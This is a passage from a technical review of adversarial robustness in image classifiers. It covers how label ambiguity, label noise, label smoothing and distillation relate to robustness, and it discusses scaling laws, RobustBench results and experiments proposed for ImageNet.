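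| Wide ResNet | 24% | 4.1 | 35% | 2.2 |
| ResNet | 15% | 6.1 | 23% | 3.1 |
| DenseNet | 17% | 6.9 | 19% | 3.0 |
| VGG | 7% | 7.9 | 8% | 4.1 |
| Shake-Shake | 39% | 4.0 | 39% | 2.1 |
| ResNeXt | 25% | 4.2 | 24% | 2.7 |
| PyramidNet | 22% | 5.7 | 19% | 2.8 |

Human labels halved the average loss, from 5.65 to 2.83. Average accuracy rose from about 21% to 24.5%, mostly because of three kinds of ResNet. Accuracy rose for five designs, fell for two and stayed the same for one.

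Under PGD, accuracy was 0% for every network trained on hard labels and 1% for every network trained on human labels. The loss rose more slowly in the networks trained on human labels and soon levelled off. Peterson and colleagues conclude that these networks take much more effort to attack. The accuracy figures don't support this, because the same attack with the same budget defeated both kinds of network almost completely.

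### Why a lower loss can mislead

Cross-entropy depends on how confident a network is as well as on whether its answer is right. Suppose an attack has fooled a two-class network, and the correct class's logit is now 6 below the other one. The loss is log(1 + e⁶), or about 6.0. Halving all the network's logits would reduce the difference to 3 and the loss to about 3.05, but it wouldn't change any of the network's answers, so every attack that worked before would still work.

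Training on human labels has a similar effect, since it teaches the network to leave some probability for other classes. An average loss of 5.65 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.35% for the official class, and a loss of 2.83 to about 6%. In a ten-class task, a network that assigns 6% to the official class is still wrong. Lower confidence in wrong answers is useful, for example when a program passes uncertain pictures to a person, but it doesn't make the network robust in the usual sense.

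Label smoothing lowers confidence without using any information about the picture. It replaces the hard label with

target = 1 − α for the recorded class, and α/(K − 1) for each of the other K − 1 classes

where α is a small number such as 0.1. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the best logit gap between the recorded class and any other is log(0.9 × 999 / 0.1), or about 9.1. With a hard label, a larger gap always lowers the loss. Smoothing treats all the wrong classes alike, so a picture of a desk and a mouse gets no more probability for "mouse" than for "strawberry".

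Smoothing could also mask gradients. It penalises gaps both above and below 9.1, so a network that fits the smoothed labels closely has nearly the same gap on every training picture. The gap may then be almost flat very close to a picture but fall sharply a little further away. FGSM may therefore choose a poor direction, while PGD has a better chance of finding the slope.

A gain under FGSM alone is therefore weak evidence that any label-softening method, including ReLabel, makes classifiers more robust. PGD easily found adversarial examples for the CIFAR-10H networks, which shows that they had no lasting protection.

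### Redrawing labels at random

Another experiment with CIFAR-10H bears on whether conflicting labels do harm. Instead of soft labels, Peterson and colleagues gave some networks hard labels, drawing a new label for each picture at random from people's answers in every pass through the data. If 60% of people had called a picture a cat and 40% a dog, its label was "cat" in about 60% of the passes and "dog" in the others. They then used cross-entropy to measure how closely each network's predictions matched the distribution of people's answers for new pictures, with lower values meaning a closer match.

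| Labels used in the last stage of training | VGG | DenseNet | PyramidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official hard labels | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Mixed pairs of pictures and labels (mixup) | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Average human distribution for each class | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Human distribution for each picture | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Hard label redrawn in every pass | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The redrawn labels worked as well as the soft ones, even though they conflicted from one pass to the next. This fits the earlier calculation that a network can learn the full label distribution from conflicting hard labels. It is evidence against the claim that conflicting labels alone make a network learn a worse rule.

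In ImageNet, however, each photograph keeps the same label throughout training, so a network can memorise it, which it couldn't do if the label kept changing. If ambiguity does harm on ImageNet, this memorisation is a more likely cause than the conflict between labels.

Peterson and colleagues did not report attacks on the networks trained with redrawn labels or with the average distribution for each class. Testing the class-average networks would be particularly useful, because if they resisted FGSM as well as the networks trained on the full human distributions, knowing which individual pictures are ambiguous would add no protection.

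### Finer classes

Sanyal and colleagues first tested finer classes on the small discs from their example of overly simple boundaries. They gave each disc its own class, trained a network to tell them apart, and merged its predictions back into the original two classes. The resulting boundary was more complex than that of an ordinarily trained network and lay farther from the data. Adversarial training produced a boundary that was even more complex and even farther from the data.

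In their CIFAR-100 experiment, too, the network trained on fine classes was more robust. Fine classes such as maple and oak are easy to confuse, so this network probably learned from more ambiguous labels than the one trained on broader groups. But the test counted only changes from one group to another as errors. Switching from "maple" to "oak" didn't count, so the score didn't include any harm from ambiguity within a group.

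Sanyal and colleagues combined the fine classes by adding up the logits in each group. This is a possible weakness, because a group's probability is the sum of its classes' probabilities, and the two methods can give different answers. For example, if one group has the logits 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0 and another has 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the softmax gives the first group 89% of the probability, but the second has the larger logit sum, 6 against 5.

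Adding five logits can also produce much larger gaps between groups than a network trained directly on the groups would have. Large gaps can mask the gradients that PGD, the attack used in the test, relies on. Repeating the test with summed probabilities and AutoAttack would show whether the gain is real. Using finer classes remains one of the more promising changes to labels, since the theorem on feature averaging supports the same idea, but it is the opposite of merging ambiguous classes.

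### What adversarial training leaves unfitted

In one comparison by Sanyal and colleagues, adversarial training made a ResNet-50 fit fewer of its training labels. The network fitted 99.98% of them after ordinary training, 97.23% after training against L2 attacks with a budget of 0.25, and 86.03% with a budget of 1. Accuracy on unaltered test pictures also fell, from 95.25% to 92.77% and 81.62% respectively.

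To find out which labels an adversarially trained network fails to fit, researchers gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's training digits. An ordinarily trained network fitted every label. A network trained against PGD attacks with a budget of 0.3 failed to fit the labels of 997 training digits, and 994 of those labels were random. Adversarial training therefore left almost no correct labels unfitted in this test.

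The network still fitted most of the wrong labels, though. MNIST has 60,000 training digits, so about 9,000 had random labels, and roughly 8,100 of these were wrong because a random label is right about a tenth of the time. Even if all 994 rejected labels were wrong, the network fitted about 7,100 wrong labels, or seven out of eight. In the theorems on wrong labels, rejecting that many would increase the amount of training data needed for guaranteed vulnerability by only about 14%. Rejecting wrong labels is therefore unlikely to be the main reason why adversarial training works.

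Sanyal and colleagues also found mislabelled pictures in CIFAR-10 and the original MNIST by inspecting the training errors of adversarially trained networks. These networks therefore fail to fit some wrong labels, but inspecting their training errors can't show how many others they fit.

Some of the labels that an adversarially trained network fails to fit are correct. Sanyal and colleagues took several test pictures that such a network misclassified and paired each with a very similar training picture that it had also failed to fit. An ordinarily trained network classified both pictures in each pair correctly. The training pictures looked unlike most others in their class, and the CIFAR-10 pictures that the adversarially trained network did not fit had higher memorisation scores than average. The network apparently can't distinguish a rare but correctly labelled picture of a dog from a picture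 of a cat mislabelled "dog".

An ambiguous picture with a less common label may look like the same kind of exception. If most similar pictures are labelled "desk", an adversarially trained network may fail to fit a picture labelled "mouse" and classify it as "desk" instead. That answer is also valid, so a scoring rule that accepts any valid label would count it as correct. Removing wrong labels from the dataset would eliminate some of these exceptions, but the rare pictures would remain.

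### When an attack makes a label less accurate

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that adversarial training creates label noise even in a perfectly labelled dataset, because each attacked picture keeps the label of the original. Suppose everyone would call the original picture a dog, but 10% of people would choose another class after the attack. The training label still gives "dog" a probability of 100%. Dong and colleagues count this mismatch as 10% label noise, and it affects the whole training set if the attack changes every picture in this way.

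This use of the term is broader than usual. "Dog" is still the most probable label for the attacked picture, so it isn't a mistake in the ordinary sense. But the hard label gives "dog" a probability of 1, which is too high, and a soft label that gives it 0.9 would be more accurate.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on this noise. It assumes that the recorded labels of the original pictures follow the true label distribution and that the attacker takes one step to lower the true probability of the recorded label. With probability at least 1 − δ,

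label noise ≥ (ε/2) · (1 − q) · (σ_m/L) − (ε²/4) · σ_M − √(log(2/δ) / 2N)

Here ε is the perturbation budget, N is the number of training pictures and q is the average true probability of the recorded labels. L limits how quickly the true probability can change from one picture to a nearby one, and σ_m and σ_M describe how sharply it curves within the budget. Nobody knows these last three quantities for photographs, so the formula can't predict an actual noise rate. The final term is small, about 0.006 with 50,000 pictures and δ = 0.05.

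The factor 1 − q depends on how ambiguous the pictures are. If every picture has only one possible label, q is 1 and the bound does not guarantee any noise. For pictures whose labels split 99 to 1, q, the average probability of the recorded label, is 0.99² + 0.01², so 1 − q is about 0.02. For the desk pictures, with a 60–40 split, 1 − q is 0.48, which makes the first term about 24 times as large. By this reasoning, an attack can make labels inaccurate most easily on ambiguous pictures.

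Dong and colleagues use this noise to explain robust overfitting, in which a network's robust accuracy on test pictures falls if adversarial training continues too long. To test the effect of attacked pictures apart from the rest of adversarial training, they made attacked versions of 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures once, kept the original labels, and trained a network on this fixed set in the ordinary way. With an attack budget of 16/255, the network's test error first fell and then rose clearly. This did not happen with unaltered pictures or with pictures that had random pixel noise of up to 80/255.

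The comparison shows that altering the pixels isn't enough to cause overfitting. It fits the view that attacked pictures no longer match their labels, but it doesn't measure how people would label them. Bartoldson and colleagues' picture of a horse that came to look partly like a dog is more direct evidence, but it is only one example.

In another test, Dong and colleagues trained adversarially on only the training pictures whose recorded labels several networks predicted most confidently. The results fitted their prediction that robust overfitting weakens as label quality improves. Selecting pictures this way comes close to removing ambiguous ones, but it probably also removed mislabeled and unusual ones. Less overfitting also doesn't necessarily mean higher robust accuracy, because a network can avoid overfitting and still learn little.

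Their correction replaces the label of each attacked picture in four steps:

1. Train a first network adversarially with the recorded labels.
2. Use this network's probabilities as an estimate of the label distribution of an attacked picture.
3. Adjust how spread out these probabilities are, and mix them with the recorded label. An automatic procedure chooses both settings to reduce the estimated noise as far as possible.
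4. Train a second network adversarially on the new soft labels.

Dong and colleagues report that this nearly eliminates robust overfitting and improves results across several datasets and network designs. The first network may give a picture a soft label because the original was ambiguous, because the attack changed it, or because the network has learned too little, and the method does not separate these causes. The improvement therefore supports using soft labels in adversarial training but doesn't show that ambiguity in the original dataset was the problem.

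### Why adding label noise can help

Two other methods from 2021 seem to give conflicting evidence on whether better labels improve robustness. Low-temperature distillation replaces hard labels with a teacher network's probabilities, on the view that hard labels describe ambiguous pictures badly. NoiLIn deliberately puts wrong labels into adversarial training, yet it also reduces robust overfitting.

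The temperature T in distillation is a number that divides the teacher's logits before the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

A high temperature softens every label, including those of clear pictures. Suppose a teacher's two leading logits differ by 0.41 on an ambiguous picture and by 9 on a clear one. At T = 1, the leading class gets about 60% on the ambiguous picture and 99.99% on the clear one. At T = 5, it gets 52% and 86%, so the clear picture's label assigns 14% to a wrong class. A low temperature softens mainly the labels of ambiguous pictures and keeps those of clear pictures nearly hard.

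Temperature can also mask gradients. An early defence called defensive distillation trained networks at a high temperature and then reset the temperature to 1, which made the logits much larger. The defence looked strong until better attacks broke it. A method that uses distillation therefore needs to be tested against the same strong attacks as any other defence.

NoiLIn's success is easier to understand once one notices that it draws new wrong labels in every pass through the data. Suppose each picture keeps its recorded label with probability 1 − η and otherwise gets one of the other K − 1 classes at random. Over many passes, the average loss is

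−(1 − η) log p_y − (η/(K − 1)) · Σ_{i ≠ y} log p_i

This equals the label smoothing loss with α = η. With ten classes and η = 0.1, the network trains, on average, as if each target gave 0.9 to the recorded class and about 0.011 to each of the others. If an attack spreads 10% of a picture's true label distribution evenly over the other classes, these redrawn labels match the attacked picture better than the original hard label.

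The flipped labels in Sanyal and colleagues' experiments stayed fixed, so the network could memorise them and create a region of wrong predictions around each mislabelled image. Redrawing labels during training prevents this because no single answer fits every draw. The results are therefore compatible. Fixed wrong labels harm a network that fits them, while redrawn labels, or soft labels with the same average, can protect it from overconfidence. Redrawn labels worked as well as soft ones on CIFAR-10H, which supports this reading, although that test used ordinary training.

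NoiLIn's random labels contain no information about which pictures are ambiguous. If they help about as much as a teacher's probabilities, the benefit comes mainly from softer targets. Low-temperature distillation supports the argument from ambiguous labels only to the extent that it does better than plain label smoothing with the same average confidence.

### The missing ImageNet experiment

None of these studies shows how better labels affect an ImageNet classifier's robustness to a strong attack. A good test would change only the labels and keep the images, architecture and training schedule the same.

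Labelling the whole training set by hand is probably unrealistic. *Re-labeling ImageNet* notes that the five experts on Shankar's team needed more than three months for 2,000 images. At that rate, 1.28 million images would take them at least 160 years. A smaller experiment could follow the design of CIFAR-10H. Researchers would fine-tune an ImageNet-trained network on nine tenths of the validation images, using the labels from Volkov and colleagues, and attack it on the remaining tenth. They would repeat this with a different tenth held out each time until every image had been used for testing.

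After dropping the images with no valid label, they would train otherwise identical networks on six sets of labels:

1. ImageNet's recorded labels.
2. One valid label per image, drawn at random once and then fixed.
3. One valid label per image, chosen by a consistent rule, such as always preferring "desk" to "mouse".
4. Soft labels that divide the probability equally among the valid classes.
5. Soft labels that are just as spread out, but with random classes in place of the additional valid ones.
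6. A complete list of valid labels, with a separate yes-or-no output for each class.

Comparing the recorded labels with the randomly drawn valid ones would show the effect of removing wrong labels. Comparing the random choice of valid labels with the consistent one would isolate the effect of conflicting labels. Comparing the two kinds of soft label would show whether the information about ambiguity matters or only the softness does. The network with yes-or-no outputs would need a control with the same outputs, trained on the recorded labels, because changing the outputs alone can affect accuracy.

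Volkov and colleagues also recorded where each object is in the picture, so the training program could give each crop only the labels of the objects in it. Each comparison would have to use the same rule for labeling crops. Otherwise, an apparent benefit of multiple labels might come from correcting the crops' labels, as it might in ReLabel.

The network would have learned from ImageNet's recorded labels before this stage, so a small difference might only mean that the additional training was too short. A larger experiment would train networks from the start on machine-made labels for the full training set. Such labels are already public in *MultiLabel ImageNet-1K Train Annotations with Selected Masks*, which lists classes and confidence scores for the training images, with the regions they refer to. For example, it gives one picture of a tench, a kind of fish, the additional label "lakeside"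 with a confidence of 0.50. Machine-made labels contain mistakes, so people would have to check a sample to estimate how many labels in each training set were wrong.

Testing with AutoAttack would guard against mistaking masked gradients for robustness. For ordinarily trained networks, researchers should again compare the smallest changes that fool each one, since robust accuracy at 4/255 would probably be zero. They should repeat the comparison with adversarially trained networks, for which robust accuracy at 4/255 is informative.

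For images with several valid labels, the attack should aim for an invalid one. Results for clear and ambiguous images should be reported separately. If conflicting labels damage the rule that a network learns, training on the consistent labels should make the network harder to fool even on photographs of a single object. If conflicting labels only bring a few related classes closer together, the gain in robustness should be limited to images from those classes.

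## Whether more training data makes classifiers more robust

Classifiers have become considerably more robust as researchers have trained them adversarially on more images, but little of the gain seems to come from resolving ambiguous labels. In theory, extra data could either help or harm robustness. A classifier can need many more examples to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images accurately, so a larger dataset should help. But a network that fits every label exactly also fits more wrong labels as the dataset grows.

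### One example or a hundred

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed an artificial task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a list of d numbers:

x = y · θ + σ · g

Here θ is a fixed pattern of length √d, g is random noise that follows a bell curve in each of the d places, and σ sets the strength of the noise. They proved that a single example is enough to learn this task with at most 1% error, as long as σ is no larger than a small constant times d^(1/4). The learner multiplies the example by its label to get a template, w = y · x. To classify a new input, it multiplies each number in the input by the matching number in the template, adds the products, and outputs the sign of the sum.

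Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. For a new input of class +1, the sum averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the learner makes fewer than one mistake in 10,000. The absolute values of the template's entries add up to about 40,700, so an attacker who can shift each number in the input by ε can lower the sum by about 40,700ε. A shift of 0.25, a twentieth of the noise level σ, lowers the sum by about 10,200 and makes the learner misclassify slightly more than half of all inputs.

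The noise in the template does little harm on ordinary inputs, because the noise in those inputs is unrelated to it and the products of the two mostly cancel out. An attacker can match each small change to the template's noise, so that all the changes push the sum in the same direction. Averaging 100 examples cuts the noise in the template to a tenth and the total size of the template's entries to about 10,100. The same shift of 0.25 then lowers the sum by only 2,500, and the attacker needs a shift of about 1 to flip the classification of half the inputs.

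In general, for budgets between ¼ · d^(−1/4) and ¼, averaging n examples keeps the error under attack at or below 1% if

n ≥ C · ε² · √d

where C is a constant. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method can manage with many fewer. If n is at most c · ε² · √d / log d, for another constant c, the expected error under attack is at least (1 − 1/d)/2. Always naming the same class would do about as well. The square root of d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for an ImageNet photograph, but the theorem doesn't specify the constants, and photographs are not a fixed pattern plus noise.

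In this model, the learner needs more data to be robust because resisting an attack takes a more precise estimate of θ than classifying ordinary inputs does. Ambiguity is not the cause, since in the example with 10,000 numbers, a classifier that used the true θ would practically never make a mistake, which means almost every input has one clear label.

How much extra data robustness requires also depends on the kind of data. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every number in an input is +1 or −1. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers need many more for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each number to +1 or −1 needs only one example to be robust, because rounding removes any change smaller than 1. The pixels in MNIST's images are nearly all black or white, and adding a rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of training images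 it needed to become robust.

CIFAR-10's colour photographs offer no such shortcut. An adversarially trained network classified nearly all of the training pictures correctly even under attack, but only 47% of the test pictures, compared with about 87% of test pictures without an attack. Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and found that as the subsets grew, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. They suggested from these results that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures may be too few to make a standard network robust.

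### Extra data with wrong labels

According to the theorems on label noise, more training data can make a classifier less robust, because a network that fits wrong labels must become vulnerable once it has enough data. The results in which more data improves robustness can also be true, because they describe a different way of learning.

Suppose 10% of the labels in the Gaussian example are wrong. A learner that averages examples will subtract the pattern instead of adding it one time in ten, which shrinks the pattern in its template to 80% of full strength. It needs 156 examples to do as well as it would with 100 correctly labelled ones. More data still helps, because an average doesn't have to reproduce any single label. A learner that must reproduce every label learns about one more wrong answer for every ten examples added, and attackers can move inputs towards any of those mislabelled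 examples to cause an error.

How much the share of wrong labels matters therefore depends on how closely the network fits them. If 5% of labels are wrong, a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 contains 2,500 wrong labels and one the size of ImageNet contains 64,000. These only slow learning if the network fits none of them, but if it fits them all, extra data can do harm. The theorems guarantee this harm only for unrealistically dense datasets.

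Adversarial training affects how many wrong labels a network fits. Paleka and Sanyal cite 2021 experiments by Zhu and colleagues as evidence that adversarially trained networks do not memorise wrong labels. This claim is probably too strong, because the network in the earlier MNIST test still fitted about seven out of eight. Any wrong label that an adversarially trained network fits may also do more damage, because the network learns to give the wrong answer everywhere within the perturbation budget around the mislabelled picture. An attacker could then reach this region from up to twice the budget away from that picture.

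The number of passes through the data also matters, because a network can memorise the label of a picture it sees hundreds of times but has little chance to memorise one it sees only once. The largest experiments on adversarial training mostly used pictures the network had not already seen, so they are a good test of how far extra data can help when memorisation is weak.

### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

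A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's performance from its size and the amount of training data. To find one for adversarial training, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. They used image generators of varying quality and made enough images that, with rare exceptions, no network trained on the same image twice.

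They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. A lower FID is better, and their generators ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. Writing F for the FID, N for the number of weights and D for the number of training pictures, one of their formulas is

loss = A / N^α + B · (1 + F)^t / D^β + E · (1 + F)^s

The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The loss combines performance on unaltered and attacked pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the number of pictures grows, and the third is a floor that neither a larger network nor more pictures can lower. Picture quality appears twice because worse pictures make extra data less useful and raise the floor.

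They estimate the floor at 0.48 for perfect synthetic pictures and 0.56 for pictures with an FID of 1.76. These rounded figures imply an exponent s of about 0.15, which would put the floor at about 0.73 for an FID of 14. A network trained on unlimited mediocre pictures would therefore still do much worse than one trained on unlimited good ones.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a larger computing budget between network size and dataset size. With good images, 100 times as much computing is best used on a network about 9 times as large and a dataset about 11 times as large. A simpler method that Bartoldson and colleagues applied to the worst generator instead gave about 29 times as many weights and only 3.5 times as many images.

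They tested these recommendations with new networks. One with 79 million weights reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, almost a point above an earlier leading network that had 267 million weights and used the same training compute. Another was trained only on synthetic pictures and reached 71.7%. The largest was trained on seven synthetic pictures for every real one and reached 73.71%. Its training set included 300 million different synthetic pictures, 6,000 times the number of real training pictures in CIFAR-10.

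Further gains would take far more computation. The law predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Matching human performance, which Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10^21 for their best network. They estimate that 10^30 operations would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time 3,000 years.

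The prediction therefore extends the law to almost a billion times the compute used by the best network, and the law is based on one family of networks and one benchmark. A better training method or network design could change its constants. The plateau is also weak evidence about ambiguous labels in the dataset, because the team attributes the matching limit on human performance to attacks that change what a picture shows.

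### The best robust accuracy so far

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, maintain a public ranking of robust networks, which they test with AutoAttack and sometimes with additional attacks. The best networks in its 2026 tables are:

| Benchmark and L∞ budget | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
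| ImageNet, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

The CIFAR-10 network is the largest one from the scaling study.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) noted that the newest network in RobustBench dated from 2024. It reported accuracy under attack of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet for two networks that use the MeanSparse method, while RobustBench lists the same networks at 73.10% and 58.92%. RobustBench's lower figures probably come from additional attacks, since its maintainers want to show the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced.

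*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes adversarial training as still the most effective defence, but the method lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the ten most robust ImageNet networks average 77.9% accuracy on these images, 13 percentage points below the best ordinary network. The 30 robust ImageNet networks are on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design.

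*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest ImageNet result, 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, more than 11 points above the best network in the RobustBench ranking. Its method, AdvXL, limits the computation needed by training in two stages. The network first trains on 112×112-pixel images with a one-step attack, then briefly on 224×224-pixel images with a three-step attack.

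The 11-point gain cannot be credited to more data alone, because the network and the kind of label also changed. The record network has about a billion weights, while the largest adversarially trained networks before it had about 200 million. It was trained on DataComp-1B, which has about 1.3 billion captioned web images, a thousand times as many as ImageNet's training set.

RobustBench contains some closer comparisons. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained a network called WideResNet-70-16 with and without extra pictures:

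| Benchmark and budget | Without extra pictures | With extra pictures | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 57.14% | 65.87% | 8.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 74.50% | 80.53% | 6.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 30.03% | 36.88% | 6.9 points |

The networks in each row have the same design and come from the same paper, so most of the gain is probably due to the extra pictures. Together with the scaling law, this is good evidence that more data makes adversarially trained networks more robust, as Schmidt and colleagues had predicted.

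### Thirty-six models and up to 22 billion images

Most image models are not adversarially trained, and the evidence that more data protects them is weaker. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 existing models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It measured the attack success rate, which is the share of the ImageNet images a model classifies correctly before an attack that it gets wrong afterward.

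Their attacks were very different from PGD or AutoAttack. All were black-box attacks, meaning the attacker did not use the model's weights or gradients, and none had a limit on the size of the change. Some randomly shifted the colours, contrast or brightness, and others laid patterns of circles, squares or diamonds over the picture. The tests also included manipulations with objects from COCO, another photograph collection, and ordinary corruptions and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes.

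Averaged over the six kinds of attack, the success rate followed

attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

A tenfold increase in training images was associated with a drop of 3.2 percentage points. In a separate fit, a tenfold increase in model weights was associated with a drop of 13.4 points.

Each of these formulas includes only dataset size or model size, although larger models usually learn from larger datasets (the correlation between the two was 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the effect of ten times as much data shrank to 0.46 points, while that of ten times as many weights stayed at 12.5. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would then lower the success rate by only about 2 points, compared with 13.5 under the formula based on dataset size alone.

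Even the joint fit can't isolate the effect of data, because the models also differ in design, training method and how carefully their makers selected the images. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. Two SigLIP models came close, but they were trained on about 155 times as many images. Swinv2-L, trained on just 14 million labelled images, had a rate of 16.8%, lower than the rates for many models trained on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned web images.

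Comparisons within one family of models are more informative. Among CLIP models with the same design, those with more training data almost always did better. But their datasets came from different sources, so image and caption quality may explain part of the difference.

These results provide little evidence about robustness to small, targeted changes. Robustness to corruption can also conflict with robustness to attack. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 74.4% of pictures correctly in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Under AutoAttack, however, the ordinary network's accuracy is zero, while the other three score between 49% and 60%. Fog is an extreme case, since adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption. Zimmerli and colleagues recommend testing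 whether their trends hold for attacks that use gradients.

### More images or more labels

Collecting more images shows the network more of the variety within each class, while collecting more labels for each image describes more accurately what is in the images it already has. If ambiguous labels were the main reason that networks need so much data, both should help, and labeling each image completely should make many of the extra images unnecessary.

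In the Gaussian model, extra labels for the same examples add almost no robustness. If 100 people label a single example, they all give the same answer and the noise in the template doesn't change, so an attacker still needs a shift of only 0.25. Using 100 different examples raises the required shift to about 1. Even if 10% of the labels were wrong, correcting all of them would help an averaging learner only as much as collecting 56% more examples.

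This model leaves out some of the ways photographs can be ambiguous. With more images, a network is less likely to learn the rarer label by chance, but the gap between "desk" and "mouse" in the ideal classifier stays narrow.

Ambiguous test images are too rare in CIFAR-10 to account directly for the gains from extra training data. Only about 2% of the test images have highly uncertain labels, while Gowal and colleagues' extra images raised robust accuracy by 8.7 points, so most of the newly protected images must be fairly clear. The extra images could still have improved the network's answers on clear test images by resolving conflicts between training labels, but no experiment has demonstrated this.

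The best 2019 network in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table comes from the paper *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. It scores 59.53%, more than 4 points above any other network from that year, and its extra training pictures had no human labels. The synthetic pictures used later had no human labels either. In both cases, networks became more robust without anyone recording a second valid label for a picture.

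Softening the labels alone seems to have helped less than adding new images. Low-temperature distillation, which trains networks on a teacher's soft labels, reaches 56.94% and 57.71% with two network designs in the same table. These results are each less than one percentage point above the best 2020 results for those designs, 56.17% and 56.82%. The comparison is rough because the training methods also differ in other ways.

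Some of the benefit of better synthetic pictures may come from better labels. A poor generator asked for a horse may produce something that looks partly like a dog, which would then enter the training set with a doubtful label. The FID compares the pictures' overall statistics and doesn't measure whether each picture matches its label, so the scaling law can't separate the effect of clearer pictures from that of more accurate labels. People could check how accurate the labels are by labelling a sample from each generator themselves.

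Label ambiguity could matter more on ImageNet, where AdvXL is the hardest case to interpret. Its training data may have provided both more images and more complete labels, since a caption can mention both the desk and the mouse in a photo. But many web captions are vague or leave objects out. AdvXL's network was also about five times as large as earlier ones. DINOv2 learned its main features without any labels, which suggests that broad robustness doesn't require complete labels, although Zimmerli and colleagues tested it only with black-box attacks.

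An experiment with four training sets could separate the two effects on ImageNet. Researchers would adversarially train the same network on either a tenth or all of the training images, labeling each image with either its one recorded label or all valid labels. They would train every network for the same number of steps and attack it with AutoAttack, counting only invalid answers as errors. If extra images help mainly by resolving ambiguity, they should help much less once the labels are complete. If the benefit stays the same, extra images help for some other reason, such as allowing the network to learn each class's pattern more precisely.
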